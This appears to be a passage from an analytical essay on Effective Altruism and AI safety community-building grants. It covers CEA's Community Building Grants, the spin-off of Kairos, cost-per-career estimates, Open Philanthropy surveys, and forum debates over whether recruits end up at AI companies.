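Besceli argues that people who mainly want to fill AI safety jobs would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly. Many senior people in EA already favoured separate groups, at least for students. In an August 2023 survey, 41 people invited to a meeting of EA leaders rated whether the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups. Their agreement averaged 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also agreed, at an average of 5.6, that most EA outreach should include AI safety, so they were not proposing to take the subject out of EA groups.

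In April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which was supporting both EA and AI safety student groups, announced that it would turn its help for AI safety groups into an independent project led by Agustín Covarrubias. The AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, and CEA had seen early evidence that some of the methods didn't transfer well. A separate organization could also appeal to organizers with no interest in EA. The project became Kairos, founded in mid-2024.

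The split soon affected funding too. CEA's support grants pay for expenses such as books, food and venues, usually $2,000 to $8,000 a year per group. By January 2025, CEA was telling AI safety groups that they were ineligible for these grants (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025). That July, Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's funding for most university AI safety groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes a single programme for student organizers that combines this funding with Kairos's existing mentoring.

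Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its Pathfinder programme has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. At $25 million a year, Kairos has about ten times the budget that Community Building Grants had in 2024, although it also runs a large research training programme and career workshops. A funder that wants more people in AI safety therefore no longer has to rely on general EA groups to find them. That could relieve the pressure on those groups or make them look like an expensive way to recruit.

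AI Safety India holds a Community Building Grant for 2026, even though CEA had been moving AI safety groups elsewhere. There appears to be no public explanation. The grant doesn't clearly break CEA's 2025 rule, because the rule was about expenses and Community Building Grants mainly pay salaries. Kairos's programme was built for university groups, so a national group may not have fitted. India was already among the Community Building Grants programme's locations in April 2024, and AI Safety India may have grown out of the group funded then, but that is a guess.

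### Has the emphasis on AI grown?

The 2024 EA Survey found that respondents who were more engaged in EA gave AI risk a higher priority. But the survey covers anyone in EA who chose to answer, and most of them have never run a funded group. The pattern may arise because people come to worry about AI as they learn more, or because those who already worry about it are more likely to stay.

Besceli thinks the second process is important. He says people who share EA's principles but doubt its usual conclusions seem less "aligned" to others, look like weaker candidates for opportunities, and gradually drift away. This could happen in a group run entirely by volunteers, so a group's growing interest in AI wouldn't show that a grant had caused it.

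A better test would compare the priorities of funded organizers and their members before and after a grant, or compare them with those of similar unfunded groups. No such data appears to be public. The available evidence is mixed. The employers CEA planned to count in 2018 included global poverty and animal welfare organizations, and ten of the eleven grantees for 2026 are general EA groups, but in 2023 the head of the groups team was asking organizers to bring up AI safety early.

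The criteria could also have narrowed without CEA deciding to narrow them. In 2018, CEA planned to count jobs at any organization on 80,000 Hours' job board, and since 2025, 80,000 Hours has set a higher bar on that board for jobs unrelated to AI. If CEA still uses the board, a member's move into global health may be less likely to count toward a renewal now than when Michael complained. It is unclear whether CEA still uses it, because there seems to be no current public list of the careers that count.

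## What is known about the careers of group members?

CEA has collected evidence about members' careers since the early years of the grants. By 2019, organizers who wanted another year of funding had to survey their group's members, submit case studies and write a general report. CEA has published little of this material, and almost none of it separates AI safety from other causes.

### The case studies CEA published

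In its review of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) identified 25 people whom it expected to have significant opportunities to do good, and whose groups had significantly influenced their ability to take those opportunities. About half had already taken roles at EA-aligned organizations or at employers they had chosen for EA reasons. These roles included internships and fellowships as well as full-time jobs. CEA thought the others had a strong chance of doing so within a few years.

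The groups had helped by, for example, introducing a person to EA, telling them about a job or talking through a change of plan. CEA called the 25 cases preliminary, said it had not investigated them thoroughly, and warned that they might overstate or understate the impact. It offered them as an illustration, so they are not a full count of the people the grants had helped.

CEA promised a full public evaluation for August 2019, but it does not seem to have appeared. The closest thing is a short passage in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups that held ten of the larger 2019 grants, each of which paid for at least a half-time organizer for a year. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA. It rated three of these cases strong, 19 moderate and 64 weak, based on how much good it expected the change to do and how much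 of the change it credited to the group.

The strong example in the review was a technical researcher at a longtermist organization who had attended more than 20 group events in a year. A group retreat led this person to technical workshops and to coaching from 80,000 Hours. The weak example worked at an "EA-adjacent" organization and thought they would never have considered the job without their group. The group's influence was large in this case, so the weak grade presumably reflects how much good CEA expected from the job.

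Fewer people filled in the survey than CEA had expected. Members who felt that their group had changed their lives were probably more likely to reply, and CEA was evaluating its own grants. The review gives no breakdown by cause.

CEA has done more work since then, including a study called *Indicators of CBG Group Impact*, which it doesn't seem to have made public. When Naomi N announced the programme's restructuring in March 2026, she wrote that groups had supported hundreds of people in taking next steps, but she didn't say how many had found jobs.

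### Examples from city and national groups

CEA's 2024 advertisement for a job on the programme gives some examples of group members' careers from after university groups left the programme. CEA says one group introduced somebody to AI safety, and that person then took a technical safety job at Anthropic. Other members took policy roles in AI and biosecurity, and said they would not have considered these jobs without their group. The examples also include researchers at Rethink Priorities and the founding of Lafiya Nigeria, a charity that works on access to contraception. CEA wanted people to apply for the job, so it had reason to choose its most attractive cases, and it gave no total.

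In another post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the programme's manager openly acknowledged "cherry-picking". In that post Andy Jones, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, says that AI safety "wasn't on my radar at all" before EA London. The job advertisement may well describe Jones's career too.

A member of the Washington DC group who worked on US AI policy had expected to stay in the city for only a few years, and credited the group with making a long career there seem possible. A count of people entering AI safety would not include this effect, because the member already had the job.

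Some of the programme's value also seems to have come from the organizers' own careers. Eirin Evjen worked at EA Norway from 2018 to 2021 and called the experience crucial to getting a longtermist role as chief of staff at the research organization Forethought. CEA couldn't tell whether running a group prepared people for such jobs or whether promising people were more likely to run groups.

The most important example in AI safety may be Dewi Erwan, who later became chief executive of BlueDot. In 2020 Erwan was one of three full-time organizers the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) found through application rounds for New York and Cambridge. CEA thought it probably wouldn't have made the grants that paid them if it hadn't helped the groups find organizers. BlueDot's courses began at Cambridge the next year, so the programme was paying Erwan shortly before BlueDot existed. Erwan might have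 done something similar without the grant.

### What did each career cost?

CEA offered $623,000 in its first round in 2018 and granted $874,962 in 2019, a total of about $1.5 million. That is about $60,000 for each of the 25 people in the 2019 review. If exactly half of them had taken roles, it would be about $120,000 per role.

These figures give the groups all the credit. Some of the 25 would surely have found similar work anyway, and the cost of each career that a group really caused rises as its share of the credit falls:

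| Share of outcomes the groups caused | Cost per person | Cost per role taken |
|---|---|---|
| All | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Half | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| One fifth | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The true cost could be higher than any of these figures because the total leaves out CEA's own staff, who worked the equivalent of 1.7 full-time posts on the programme in 2019. It could also be lower, because some of the 2019 money paid for work that organizers had not yet done when CEA chose its 25 cases, and the list was not meant to be complete.

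The 2020 review provides a rough check on the figures in the table. Even if its ten grants had used all the money CEA awarded in 2019, the cost would have been about $40,000 for each of the 22 moderate and strong cases, or about $290,000 for each of the three strong ones. CEA's grades already took the group's influence into account. These costs are in the same range as the table's, but they too depend on CEA's judgment.

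The 25 people could have been working on any cause, so these figures don't show the cost of an AI safety career. Calculating that would require dividing the same money by the number of people who worked on AI safety, which is smaller and unknown.

### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has gathered much more evidence about groups in general. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* explains that the funder mostly invited people whom its staff or advisors knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. When respondents listed the few things that had affected them most, they named EA groups more often than any of the other 33 influences the funder looked for.

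Respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) mentioned 66 groups. Rose gave each group "impact points" according to how much respondents said it had helped them. One version of the score weights all respondents equally, and the other gives some more weight than others.

| Groups | Share of points, unweighted | Share of points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
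| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

That leaves between a quarter and just over a third of the points for city and national groups and a few single-topic groups.

The choice of respondents probably favoured groups at top universities, which would do well in such a sample even if they were no better than groups elsewhere. According to Rose, 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top universities, compared with about 15% in the broader 2019 EA Survey. The four leading groups had also existed for longer than many of the others.

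The dates are an even bigger problem for judging the grants. Rose thought that most of the recorded influence happened between 2015 and 2018, and CEA began the programme only in 2018, so the survey may mainly show how much some groups achieved before the grants existed. It is good evidence that a group can matter to someone's career, but it provides little evidence about the effect of paying the organizer.

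### The 2023 survey

The funder repeated the survey in 2023 and published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The author, Asya, makes grants on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people and skills into the field. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and AI safety organizations, along with promising people early in their careers. They listed their four most important influences without prompting.

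| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |

Asya doesn't define "broad group", but the term probably means city and national groups, because the post elsewhere mentions local groups "at the national or city level". In the talk *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy, CEA's head of groups, also cites an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey in which city and national groups ranked among the top ten community-building efforts. Neither source confirms this reading, and even if it is right, many of the 22 people may have belonged to groups that never had a Community Building Grant.

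The 2023 results mostly capture influence from 2020 to 2022, so they match the programme's dates better than the earlier survey does. CEA was still paying organizers at leading universities for part of that time, so some of the 82 people who named a university group may have been in a funded one, but the published figures don't identify the groups.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Both surveys covered people who were already in the field or close to it and looked back at how they got there, so they can't show what usually happens to someone who joins a group. If 22 people in AI safety credit a city or national group, the success rate depends on whether those groups had 200 members or 20,000. The funder has no count of the members who lost interest, failed to find a job or decided to do something else. Rose acknowledged in 2021 that the data was mainly about success stories.

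Quite a few respondents in 2020 had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said doing so was an important part of the effect. Their experience may not apply to ordinary members who came to a few events.

The funder was also judging its own grants. Asya warns that some respondents in 2023 came through the organizations under study, and that people may have thought of projects the funder supported because they knew who was asking. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the data, but the table shows the uncorrected answers.

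### Newer evidence from CEA and its grantees

The best outcome study of a current grantee is of EA Netherlands, which hired an outside firm, Bath Social & Development Research, to interview 24 people who had been involved with the group over the previous three or four years. The interviewers didn't know which programme they were evaluating and didn't prompt people about it. According to Herbert and mariekedev, 18 of the 24 linked the group to concrete changes in their career or education, "with strong movement into AI safety".

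This is better evidence than a list of success stories, because people brought up the group themselves. But it doesn't compare them with similar people who never joined, and the 18 changes include education as well as jobs. Herbert and mariekedev don't say how many of the changes involved AI safety. Their summary comes from the group's application for another grant, although it includes some unwelcome findings. Some interviewees worried that too many people were competing for jobs in EA's main causes, and some felt a "moral burden" from EA's high expectations.

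CEA published a much larger count in February 2026, but it excludes the grants programme. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, estimate that about 2,700 people who held a high-impact job in 2025 had taken part in a CEA programme in the previous three years, up from about 2,250 a year earlier. They used LinkedIn to identify the jobs. They say they are not claiming that CEA caused all these career changes, and they don't report how many of the jobs were in AI safety.

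Li and colleagues excluded Community Building Grants partly because the annual data was poor. Grants start at different times of the year, and grantees' reports describe work from the year before. CEA also hadn't been trying to expand the programme, whose costs fell by 22% in 2025. Eight years into the programme, Rory Fenton said in the comments that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority. Fenton had joined CEA the previous month to build up its monitoring and evaluation.

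Other parts of the field have similar gaps. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an evaluator's audit of 17 training and talent programmes including BlueDot and Kairos's Pathfinder, concluded that a field spending on this scale without knowing whether its programmes work is "moving blind".

### Can anyone deliberately change careers?

Asya's case for funding this work is that someone with a little time to spend on AI safety can usually do more good by persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it than by working on it directly, because persuading the friend adds almost a whole career. This assumes that people can be persuaded to change careers. Asya thinks the evidence shows they can, even though careers might seem too haphazard for that, since 60% of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding among their top four influences.

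*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also includes nine personal accounts, which Asya admits to partly cherry-picking. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance before Cambridge's EA group and a call with 80,000 Hours made AI safety seem like a real option. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, thought friends in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had perhaps led her to take it seriously six months sooner. None of the nine credits a city or national group.

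Brewer's estimate matters because the comparison with the friend assumes that a whole career is at stake. If a group makes someone start six months earlier, its direct effect is closer to six months of work, plus whatever opportunities the early start creates. The survey question about top influences doesn't distinguish between causing a career and making it start earlier.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, raised other objections. One had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked whether the funder was subtracting the good they would have done elsewhere, such as in public health. Another commenter replied that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and policy staff, citing two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Those examples show that some moves pay off, but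 neither survey's published results subtract the value of the work people gave up, which could be large for a professional in a city group.

A third commenter expected that about half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replied that little of the field's impact came from research, and that helping others understand the situation mattered more. If that is right, counting only technical research jobs would miss most of what a group contributes. Someone else asked whether fast AI progress was a reason to do direct work instead of recruiting, and Asya answered that people often start useful work less than a year after getting involved.

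### Are jobs at AI companies a success?

Some of the same readers worried that recruiting for AI safety also supplies staff to the companies building more powerful AI. One defender of recruitment cited figures from MATS, a research training programme, showing that 49% of its alumni were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. No comparable figures appear to exist for local groups.

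The defender also argued that an equal split between capabilities and safety could still help, because far fewer people work on safety. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A critic replied that some safety research also speeds up capabilities progress, in which case readers can't tell from a job title alone which side a person has helped.

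Another commenter loosely credited earlier AI safety field-building with the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought this might make the whole effort harmful so far. Asya replied that anyone who counts the companies among its effects should also count the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks, and doubted that the world would have been better prepared without either.

The dispute affects how to count jobs at these companies, including the safety job at Anthropic that CEA listed as a success. One commenter hoped that recent recruitment would bring the companies few new employees. Asya's post is more favourable. It lists Anthropic's safety teams among the larger organizations doing AI safety work and gives an alignment researcher at OpenAI as an example of high impact.
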